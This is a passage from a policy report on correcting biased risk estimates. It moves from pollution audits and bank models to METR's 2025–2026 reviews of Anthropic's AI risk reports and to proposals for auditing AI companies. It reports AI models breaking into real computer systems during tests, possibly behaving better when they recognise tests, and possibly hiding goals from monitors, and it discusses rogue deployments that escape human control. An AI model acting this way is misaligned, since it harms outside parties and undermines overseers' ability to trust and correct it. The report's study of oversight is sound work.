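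Higher fees alone are probably not enough to make auditors more honest. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking real samples cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. Auditors who switched from inventing readings to measuring pollution would have earned less on average, so higher profits can't explain why they became more honest. Duflo and colleagues also cite research on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

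Reviewers seem to be more useful when they produce their own figure. Consultants came closer to the final cost than the Norwegian road authority did, although Odeck and colleagues had expected the opposite because the authority had far more experience. The consultants' advantage partly reflects the difficulty of judging budgets that are meant to include a margin. Frankel attributes Chile's record to panels that supply two key estimates themselves.

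Checkers also need the original data. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010), in *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management*, found that most banks tested their trading models on profits that included fees and commissions, which the models were not meant to predict. Suppose a bank reports a value-at-risk of $18.6 million when the correct figure is $23.3 million. It should have about eight exceptions a year. If it also earns a steady $5 million a day in fees and includes them in its trading result, a trading loss of $22 million appears as $17 million and does not count as an exception. The bank should then count only two or three exceptions a year, which makes the bad model look accurate.

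Who chooses the time of a check also matters. Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so factories could run their cleaning equipment that day, whereas the back-checks were unannounced. Some of the low readings at ordinary factories may have been accurate for the day of the visit but lower than usual. This can't explain the improvement under the new rules, because auditors working under those rules also arranged their visits in advance.

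Penalties seem to work better when they are prompt and likely than when they are merely large. Gujarat's most accurate auditors earned 17,500 rupees (about $350) more per audit than the least accurate, and reported pollution jumped when this bonus began. American law allows fines of more than $15,000 a day for unreported trial results, but the FDA's list of notices in July 2026 showed no fines. A bank that underestimates its risk today has to hold extra capital later, when capital may be much cheaper. No study has varied the size, timing and likelihood of a penalty separately, so their relative importance is uncertain.

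Finally, a penalty for errors in only one direction can replace one bias with another. Rating agencies became stricter when generous ratings became riskier for them, and Canada's government overestimated its deficits when it was anxious not to miss a target. Gujarat's bonus avoided this because auditors lost money for readings that were too high as well as too low. Where an underestimate would do more harm, the decision-maker can add a safety margin to an unbiased estimate. If estimators add the margin themselves, nobody else knows how large it is. Norway makes the margin visible by asking for both a P50 and a P85 figure.

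### Reforms that left no record

This report covers these eight fields because researchers have studied them, so they are not a random sample of attempts to reduce bias. Researchers need records that many organisations do not keep. British departments, for example, keep project records for only about six years, so Park had to use a baseline from elsewhere. A government that abandoned a reform after two years may have left nothing to study.

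Published results may also be more favourable than typical results. If 40 governments adopted a useless reform, about one would show a significant improvement by chance, and that one would be the most likely to attract attention. Cantarelli and colleagues' review of reference class forecasting covers only journal articles and conference papers in English, so it would miss an internal report on a failed trial. Places with little bias to remove rarely become case studies, although the review includes a study of 110 Icelandic transport projects that found no clear need for the method because existing estimates were already fairly accurate.

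This selection probably makes both method and accountability look more effective than they are. It may exaggerate the effect of accountability more, because the strongest evidence comes from a place where regulators, auditors and factories already agreed that the existing reports were unreliable. The same rules would remove less bias where most estimators are already honest.

Governments also seem not to have tried the most promising changes often enough to judge them. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives. Gujarat appears to have later adopted only part of the package tested there.

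## Outside reviews of AI companies' risk assessments, 2025–2026

Outside review of AI risk estimates is newer than the arrangements in the eight older fields. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published at least five reviews of risk estimates by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR agreed each time that the risk was low, but it became more critical of Anthropic's reasons for thinking so. The reviews show how much Anthropic let METR see and publish, and what Anthropic changed in response, but they can't show whether the estimates are biased, because no catastrophe has tested them.

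### What a risk report argues

A risk report is an AI company's published argument about how likely its models are to cause catastrophic harm. Bowman and colleagues called Anthropic's 2025 pilot a "risk report" because they were describing the existing level of risk, not arguing that it was below a limit set in advance. The pilot examined nine ways that sabotage could lead to a catastrophe. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative, such as undermining safety research.

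The pilot's conclusion rested on three general claims about Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most capable model: that it was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, that it could not reliably conceal what it did during such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is much longer and also covers automated research and biological and chemical weapons. Its section on misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, makes eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to be good at undermining Anthropic's checks unnoticed. Several of the others depend on this claim, because finding no sign of misalignment is reassuring only if the checks would have detected it.

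Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has dangerous goals, and that a harmless model always passes the checks. If the checks catch 90% of dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance to about 1%. If they catch only half, a pass lowers it to about 5%. Two people who see the same pass can therefore differ about fivefold on the remaining risk if they disagree about how many dangerous models the checks catch. Nobody has a large set of dangerous models on which to measure this.

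Anthropic states its overall conclusions in words such as "very low" rather than as probabilities. This avoids false precision but makes calibration impossible to test. NASA's managers and engineers, for example, might both have called the Shuttle's risk "low" while their estimates differed by a factor of 1,000.

### The pilot review of October 2025

METR is funded mainly by donations and does not charge AI companies for its evaluations, although companies have given it free model access and computing credits. Anthropic did not pay METR to review the pilot but did choose it, by invitation, so METR meets only part of the definition of independent review.

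METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. METR read the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, and some of the evidence behind both. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide its abilities. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers.

One of METR's questions led Anthropic to correct a mistake. Claude writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic relies partly on that reasoning to spot bad intentions. If training rewards or punishes what a model writes there, the reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to what the model will do. Anthropic first told METR that there had been a negligible amount of such training. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised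 parts of the report. Bowman and colleagues say the reviews also supported changes to how Anthropic trains its models.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed three significant and nine minor issues, some of them new. METR agreed that the risk was very low and considered Anthropic's redactions justified. It had to rely on some evidence it could not verify, including Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into each new model. It managed to interview only one employee to check the company's answers, and that employee's account was broadly consistent with them.

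Because METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic reviewed the text before publication. It made no changes.

### Two versions in March 2026

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR received it on 11 February 2026 and sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR reviewed the new version. METR published both reviews and recommended that readers use the first, because it assessed the original report.

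Publishing both versions lets readers see what the review changed. After the revision, METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. With only the second review, readers could not have judged how good Anthropic's work was before METR helped.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report and asked more than two dozen questions. It agreed that publishing the passages would mostly have harmed Anthropic without telling the public much about the risk, though it thought part of one could be made public. Anthropic could redact METR's review or veto it altogether. In the end, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the model had been trained.

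METR again agreed with the main conclusion, that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Its biggest objection was that Opus 4.6 might recognise tests as artificial and behave better in them than in real use. It was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model could not have hidden dangerous goals from the assessment. It also said it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

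The other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of the model's limits. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none of them thought better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But three had originally answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up.

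The people who gave worrying answers may have misunderstood the question. But following up only with them could only make the result more reassuring. Nobody asked the other 11 to reconsider, though some of them may have been too optimistic. METR was unsure how much pressure the follow-up had created and classed this as a minor issue, but it shows how an honest procedure can bias an estimate.

### Automated research: the May 2026 review

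In May, METR reviewed a different part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, on whether AI could automate research and thereby cause a catastrophe. This time METR found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic again relied on a staff survey, and counted one missing answer as a "no". It also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed that the risk was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field. An outside reviewer with its own measurements could therefore support a conclusion that the company's report did not support.

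METR saw additional non-public material and again wrote two reviews, one of the report as it stood and one that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* applies only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and it came after Anthropic had introduced the more capable Claude Mythos Preview in April.

### The pilot with four companies

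METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to private information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company as well as the public one. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose and saw a draft of the public report a week before publication, but they had no right to approve it.

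METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust. It expected the risk to grow within months.

METR disclosed that any company could leave the arrangement without the public knowing, up to the point where it approved the use of its private information. METR explained that, because it depends on good working relationships with the companies, it also avoided comparing them and left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main findings. It stood by its conclusions, but the option to leave silently could bias a series of such reports even if each report is accurate, because the companies with the worst results have the most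 reason to drop out. Unpublished drug trials made antidepressants look better in much the same way.

### The August 2026 report and METR's October review

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. An evaluation partner had told the models they were in a simulation but mistakenly connected them to the real internet.

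Anthropic had found three such incidents by searching about 141,000 test records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some records, which staff discovered while gathering material for METR. Those records contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. METR's request for records therefore led Anthropic to find the fourth incident.

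Reviewers had much less access for the August report's misalignment section. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto or redact the review but did neither. METR made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions.

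METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

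This makes the conclusion likely to go out of date, because an argument based on limited capability gets weaker with each more capable model, while one based on good safeguards could still hold. Anthropic's report acknowledges part of the problem by listing sudden changes in capability among its limitations.

The report also admitted mistakes, including two that Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*. It disclosed that graders had often seen the models' written reasoning during training, which was the problem METR had raised in 2025, and that some agents had run unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Admitting this is a sign of candour, but the first disclosure suggests that the 2025 review had not fully dealt with the problem.

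### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would get access similar to employees'. Six of them received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings. Anthropic can still redact sensitive information, but METR can disclose the redactions and whether its findings depend on the removed material.

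METR's first assessment under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The published report includes METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR listed what it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

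METR thus saw more evidence than before, but the public saw little of it. Commercial secrecy may justify the redactions, as may the danger that publishing the details could speed up progress at rival companies. But readers still have to trust METR's judgment, as they previously had to trust Anthropic's.

The assessment also showed that Anthropic's private and public reports differed. Anthropic had set a warning threshold at twice the pace of progress before AI began to speed it up. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain, with a central estimate just below two and an acknowledgement that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

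Anthropic's estimate of 1.97 was just below the threshold of 2. If its standard error were 0.3, there would be about a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, which would reduce that chance. But readers of the public version learned only that the figure was below the threshold. Unlike the cluster of pollution readings in Gujarat, one estimate just under a threshold is not evidence of falsification, though a small understatement is most useful to the estimator when the figure is close to the threshold.

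In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic would not necessarily stop development if they had. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the criticism that Anthropic's current safety policy no longer commits it to slow down or stop on its own when it can't show the risk is acceptable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

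| Review | Subject | METR's view of the risk | METR's view of Anthropic's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low | Mostly adequate, with three significant issues |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Several weak claims |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 | Very low | Evidence inadequate |
| October 2026 | Misalignment of the July 2026 models | Low, as a best guess | Far from adequate for ruling out misalignment |
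| November 2026 | Automated research by the July 2026 models | Low | Warning threshold plausibly crossed |

METR's repeated agreement could mean that Anthropic's estimates are about right, or that METR has inherited some of Anthropic's bias. METR's own tests make inherited bias less likely in its judgments of what the models can do than in its judgments of their goals, where METR relies more on Anthropic's evidence.

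### Disputes over independence

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could take away any authority it has, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that accountants with ties as close as some of these would have to withdraw from an audit.

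Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria rule out the conflict of interest faced by rating agencies paid by the issuers they rate, but they don't cover friendships or the need to be invited back. METR's published criticism shows that it is willing to displease Anthropic, but a reviewer without those ties might have written something different.

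Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Unlike Gujarat's auditors, METR has no official method to apply, so it could not determine the right answer just by being more independent.

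### Legal duties in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

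Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model and to use independent outside evaluators as well as their own staff. They can skip the outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they can't find anyone qualified. Companies choose the evaluators themselves and don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

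The Act mainly concerns models placed on the European market, so it is less clear how far it covers a model that a company uses only internally. This matters because the most capable model in Anthropic's August report was unreleased, and the company's staff used it heavily.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a model, to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It does not require them to use outside evaluators. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use of their models.

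SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. This ban is the closest any of these laws comes to liability for a wrong estimate, but because of the exception it mainly targets strategic misrepresentation and doesn't penalize most optimism bias. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty.

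New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to resemble California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and will create an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee the developers.

Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, also test models by agreement with the companies. They cannot block a release, but they can find problems that companies miss or would rather not publicise. The British institute published its own account of an incident during its tests of Claude Mythos 5.

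| | Who chooses the reviewer | Can the review delay a release? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The company, or the Commission for its own evaluations | No prior approval, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | The company, if it uses one | No | $1 million per violation |
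| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The company, if it uses one | No | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| British and American testing institutes | The institute tests, if the company gives it access | No | None |

A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million in Europe, but at most about €1 million for a single violation in California. In December 2026, however, the European Commission had held its power to fine for only four months, too short a time to show how readily it will use it.

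Anthropic may face another kind of liability, because it has filed a registration statement with the SEC to sell shares to the public. Investors who lose money on the shares can sue over material errors in the statement, but such suits would not directly help anyone harmed by a model.

### Other leading companies

Anthropic's reviews are the best documented, but other companies also use outside evaluators. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it asked OpenAI about a similar list of assumptions, and OpenAI publishes results from outside testers in the reports that accompany its models. Google also describes outside testing in some of its safety reports. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed the European code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, although it took part in METR's pilot with four companies.

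In September 2026, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic. Amodei has urged every leading developer to give embedded evaluators the kind of access METR now has. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consultancy Accenture. In each of these arrangements, the company still decides which outsiders get access.

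## How outside review of AI risk assessments could be designed

A company that chooses its own reviewers could let someone else choose them, or keep that choice and accept stricter rules on everything else. Two documents describe the options in the most detail. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that private auditors check AI companies' safety claims against non-public evidence. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire government-licensed verifiers.

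Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded a non-profit called AVERI to campaign for such audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). The paper's contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which could expect to do some of the auditing.

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels by how much the auditors take on trust. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. The paper loosely estimates that a first-level audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level audit $1 million or more. It recommends that the most advanced developers move to second-level audits soon.

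### Who assigns and pays the reviewer

Gujarat's auditors hid most violations when factories chose and paid them, and S&P's ratings rose when issuers began to pay. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditing to move away from direct payment by the company before the industry grows much further. Insurers could pay instead, a regulator could run a fund, or the whole industry could pay a levy. They recommend research rather than any one of these options, because little evidence shows which works. Even a levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $5 million from a company with sales of $5 billion, enough for several second-level audits.

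Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a licensed verifier, but could choose which one. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends this arrangement. He argues that verifiers would compete on their reputations, since no developer wants one that is slow, incompetent or expensive.

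Gujarat's audit firms also competed for customers, and the typical price fell below the cost of taking the samples. A company about to release a model wants a quick and favourable report at least as much as a correct one, so competition among AI verifiers could also reward leniency. King's other argument, that a verifier could lose its licence for biased work, is stronger, provided the government can recognise such work.

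Gujarat's random assignment of auditors would be hard to copy exactly in AI review. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms doing the same job, but AI reviewers are few and specialised, so a lottery might assign biologists to review computer security. A public body could instead choose among the qualified firms for each subject, as Norway's finance ministry does with its consultants. It could also give more work to reviewers whose findings had held up in repeat tests. Reviewers would then still have a reason to be accurate. The proposal to assign credit rating agencies was weak on this point.

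### Access to the evidence

The FDA could catch altered trial results because it had the original plans and the raw data. Brundage and colleagues propose similar access for AI auditors, including training records, internal risk assessments, minutes of meetings and interviews with staff. Auditors would also test versions of a model without its safety guardrails, to see what the model could do if the guardrails failed. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. Otherwise a company could improve its report by withholding the worst evidence.

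Companies have secrets to protect during outside review. A thief could copy the numbers that make up a trained model, and a reviewer who works for several companies could carry information between them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises and devices, and that different auditors see different parts of the most sensitive material. Firms considering a merger already use similar precautions. METR staff now have equipment and desks at Anthropic, so working on site is practical, at least for a few trusted people.

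Reviewers have a harder time telling whether the company has shown them everything. Anthropic's own first search of its test records missed a serious incident. Random samples of the records and protection for employees who report omissions would help. According to the online critique *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act creates a confidential channel for reporting incidents but drops the whistleblower protections that were in an earlier draft. Reviewers also need records made at the time of the events. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight starts too late without them.

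### An estimate made before seeing the company's

International forecasters seem to absorb part of a government's bias when they rely on its forecasts. An outside reviewer of an AI risk assessment could absorb a company's bias in the same way by starting from its conclusion that the risk is "very low". To prevent this, the company could hand over its evidence first and its conclusions later. The reviewer would write down an estimate before seeing the conclusions, file a dated copy with a third party, and publish any later revision beside the original.

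Neither document calls for exactly this. Brundage and colleagues come closest, because they want auditors to choose their own measures and set the criteria for success before seeing results, much as drug companies do for the FDA. The FRONTIER Act's list of what a verifier's report must contain does not include a separate estimate of the risk.

If a reviewer estimates the risk from a company's evidence before reading its argument, that estimate would still not be fully independent, because staff usually select and describe test results with an argument in mind. It would also take longer, and it might be worse than the company's, because the company knows its models better. But the reviewer can correct the estimate after reading the company's argument, and the size of the correction shows how much the argument contributed to the final estimate.

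### Unannounced repeat tests

Outside reviewers of AI risk assessments could copy Gujarat's back-checks. Suppose an AI company reports 50 test results, five of which are misleading. If a second team repeats ten of the tests, chosen at random, it has a 69% chance of repeating at least one that gave a misleading result. The company doesn't know which ten the team will choose, so it has reason to be careful with all 50.

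The FRONTIER Act would let the government order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. Brundage and colleagues say that companies should not be able to watch the tests or train their models on the questions. To test some safeguards, testers would need ordinary customer accounts, because a company might treat a known tester differently. Such testing can break a company's terms of use, so the paper proposes legal protection for people who do it in good faith.

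An AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result, as METR feared with Claude Opus 4.6. A second team using similar tests would then get the same reassuring result as the first. Repeat tests can expose careless or selective measurement by the company, but they can't correct for the model recognising the test. The company would also have to keep a copy of each tested model, or it could blame any difference in results on changes to the model.

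### Who controls publication

Companies could drop out of METR's four-company pilot without the public knowing. If each review were listed in a public register before work started, the public could at least see when a review had begun but never finished.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften it first. The company would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, with a reason for each type of redaction. If a federal or state attorney general considered a redaction too broad, the Department of Commerce would review it against the full text.

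Publication can cause harm if it shows attackers which safeguards are weak, or if it helps rivals move faster, which was Anthropic's reason for its redactions in November 2026. The bill would let officials see what the public can't. That is better than leaving the decision to the company, but the public would have to trust the officials, who might be reluctant to embarrass a leading national industry. The reviewer could reduce this problem by saying publicly how much its conclusion depends on the hidden material, as METR now can.

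### Power to delay a release

A reviewer without power over the decision may change little, as happened with the Edinburgh tram. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the US financial industry's self-regulator. By September, leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

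The FRONTIER Act does not require approval before release. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a company's release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that found such a risk would have to report it within 72 hours.

But the "imminent" standard is hard to meet when the problem is that too little is known about the risk. In October 2026, METR found that the risk was probably low but that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. That finding would probably not justify an emergency order, although it is a good reason to ask for more evidence before a more capable model comes out. A power to delay a release because the evidence is weak would cover such cases.

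Slow reviews can also cause problems. By the time METR published its May 2026 review, Anthropic had already introduced a more capable model. Delaying a release for review could keep a useful product from the public, or push a company to use the model internally instead. Brundage and colleagues would separate what changes slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, from what changes with each model. Auditors could examine the slow-changing practices once or twice a year and check only the new evidence at release. A law could also let the release go ahead after a fixed number of weeks unless the reviewer had named a specific gap in the evidence. That would limit delay, but a company could use up the time by answering questions slowly unless the countdown paused during its delays.

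### Liability and insurance

An AI company, like a bank, benefits from understating a risk when the immediate gain is larger than the expected penalty. Liability is an especially weak deterrent for catastrophes because a company can't pay more than it has. If a disaster caused $1 trillion of damage and the company had $100 billion, it would bear at most a tenth of the loss.

Insurance could bring some of that cost forward, since an insurer charges its premium before anything goes wrong and has reason to estimate the risk accurately. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI harms from ordinary policies, and to require explicit cover from companies that sell AI to the state. But they accept that insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing the most advanced models. Insurers have no record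 of AI catastrophes to base a price on, so they would have the same difficulty estimating those risks as any other reviewer.

A penalty for false statements avoids part of this problem, because a court can impose it without waiting for a catastrophe. California's law already allows such a penalty. These penalties would work better if risk reports contained claims specific enough to be proved false.

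Liability for reviewers needs more careful design. Auditors have far less money than AI companies, so Brundage and colleagues fear that liability would lead auditors to refuse to examine the riskiest models. Rating agencies responded to the threat of liability in a similar way when they refused consent to be named as experts. The FRONTIER Act would protect a licensed verifier from lawsuits over a catastrophe except in cases of wilful misconduct. Victims could therefore not sue a verifier that was merely careless, and only the regulator could act against it.

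The bill's rules for taking away a licence could push verifiers towards too much caution. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. The rules don't specifically punish false alarms. A worried verifier could therefore protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness, much as rating agencies seem to have lowered their ratings once generous ones became riskier for them. The company's freedom to choose a more lenient verifier pushes the other way, but there is no reason to expect the two pressures to cancel out. It would be better to remove both by assigning verifiers to companies and judging them on errors in either direction.

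### Checks on the reviewers

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticizes a voluntary agreement on audits between AI companies and the White House, and asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai's own firm sells AI assurance services. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body like the PCAOB, with government approval of its standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The body could ask a second auditor with the same access to repeat an audit, which is a better check than counting deficiencies. To make capture less likely, many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and the auditing industries.

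Using a second auditor depends on having enough qualified people. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessment of the most advanced AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, Apollo Research 15 to 20, and the British institute more than 100 technical staff. If six companies each needed two reviews a year, and each review took ten people three months, the work would occupy 30 people full-time. A few hundred people could manage that, but not a deep review of every new model, and they would be short of specialists in fields such as biological weapons. Brundage and colleagues suggest recruiting from universities, where many researchers have the technical skills and could use the extra income.

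A small pool also makes independence harder. Many experts own shares in AI companies, so the paper proposes banning lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit but only requiring their colleagues to disclose theirs. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor with six equal clients would exceed both thresholds, since each would provide about 17%. A reviewer that depends on a company for access to its next model also has a reason to be lenient, even if someone else pays for the review. A legal right to access would remove much of that pressure.

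The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's audit office report every year on whether there are enough verifiers and how independent they are. Those reports would reveal whether verifiers had come to serve the companies they review, though not necessarily soon enough to prevent it.

### Scoring 20 claims after six months

Reviewers can test smaller claims made by the same people with the same methods, since they cannot backtest an estimate of AI catastrophe. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies have rarely made claims specific enough to test.

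In an invented example, a company's risk report gives probabilities for 20 unwelcome events over the next six months. These include outside testers getting past a particular safeguard within 40 hours, a search of the company's records finding an AI agent that ran unmonitored for more than a day, and the next model exceeding a certain score on a test of automated research. The reviewer estimates the probabilities of the same events independently, before seeing the company's figures. Six months later, a second team checks which events happened.

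| Company's probability | Reviewer's probability | Number of events | Number expected from the company's figures | Number that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 10 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 20% | 30% | 5 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 40% | 50% | 5 | 2.0 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **20** | **3.5** | **7** |

The company gave the 20 events an average probability of 17.5%, so it expected 3.5 of them to happen, but seven did. If its figures had been right and the events independent, seven or more would have happened only about 3% of the time. The company therefore probably understated these risks, although the evidence would be weaker if a single fault, such as a broken monitoring system, had caused several of the events.

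The company's Brier score is 0.231 and the reviewer's is 0.206, so the reviewer did better. Giving every event a 35% chance would have scored 0.228, slightly better than the company. The company's figures were still somewhat informative, because the events it considered more likely did happen more often. Correcting its three probabilities to the observed 20%, 40% and 60% would have lowered its score to 0.200. Its problem was mainly calibration, the part of the error that accountability seems best able to fix.

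One report is still a weak test. If a company's probabilities were all half the true ones, and a regulator investigated whenever seven or more of the 20 events happened, the regulator would miss the bias 39% of the time. Combining several reports or adding more claims would make the test more reliable.

The reviewer should choose most of the claims to be scored, because a company that chose its own could fill the list with easy ones. The second team, rather than the company, should search for incidents, because a company that looks less hard will find fewer. The Brier score penalises probabilities that are too high as well as those that are too low, which removes the reward for overstating risks.

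### What the score cannot say about catastrophe

Suppose the same report puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next six months at 1 in 10,000. The probability of six months without a catastrophe is 99.99% if the report is right and 99% if the true chance is 1 in 100, so a half-year without one would be almost no evidence of which figure is correct. By the rule used for the Shuttle, showing that the risk was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 catastrophe-free half-years, or 15,000 years, even if the models never changed.

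If a company's other estimates were half what they should have been, reviewers still can't correct its catastrophe estimate simply by doubling it. A company may be good at predicting test scores and badly wrong about whether a model has hidden goals, or the reverse.

The score helps most when a claim that can be checked is also an input to the larger estimate. Suppose the company believes there is a 1% chance that a model will attempt serious sabotage, a 1% chance that monitoring will miss the attempt, and a 10% chance that a missed attempt will cause a catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe. If testers plant realistic attacks and the monitoring misses 10% of them, the estimate rises to 1 in 10,000. This improves the estimate, but the 1% chance that the model will attempt sabotage is still a guess. A model's own attempts may also be harder to spot than the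 planted ones.

### When no test detects the risk

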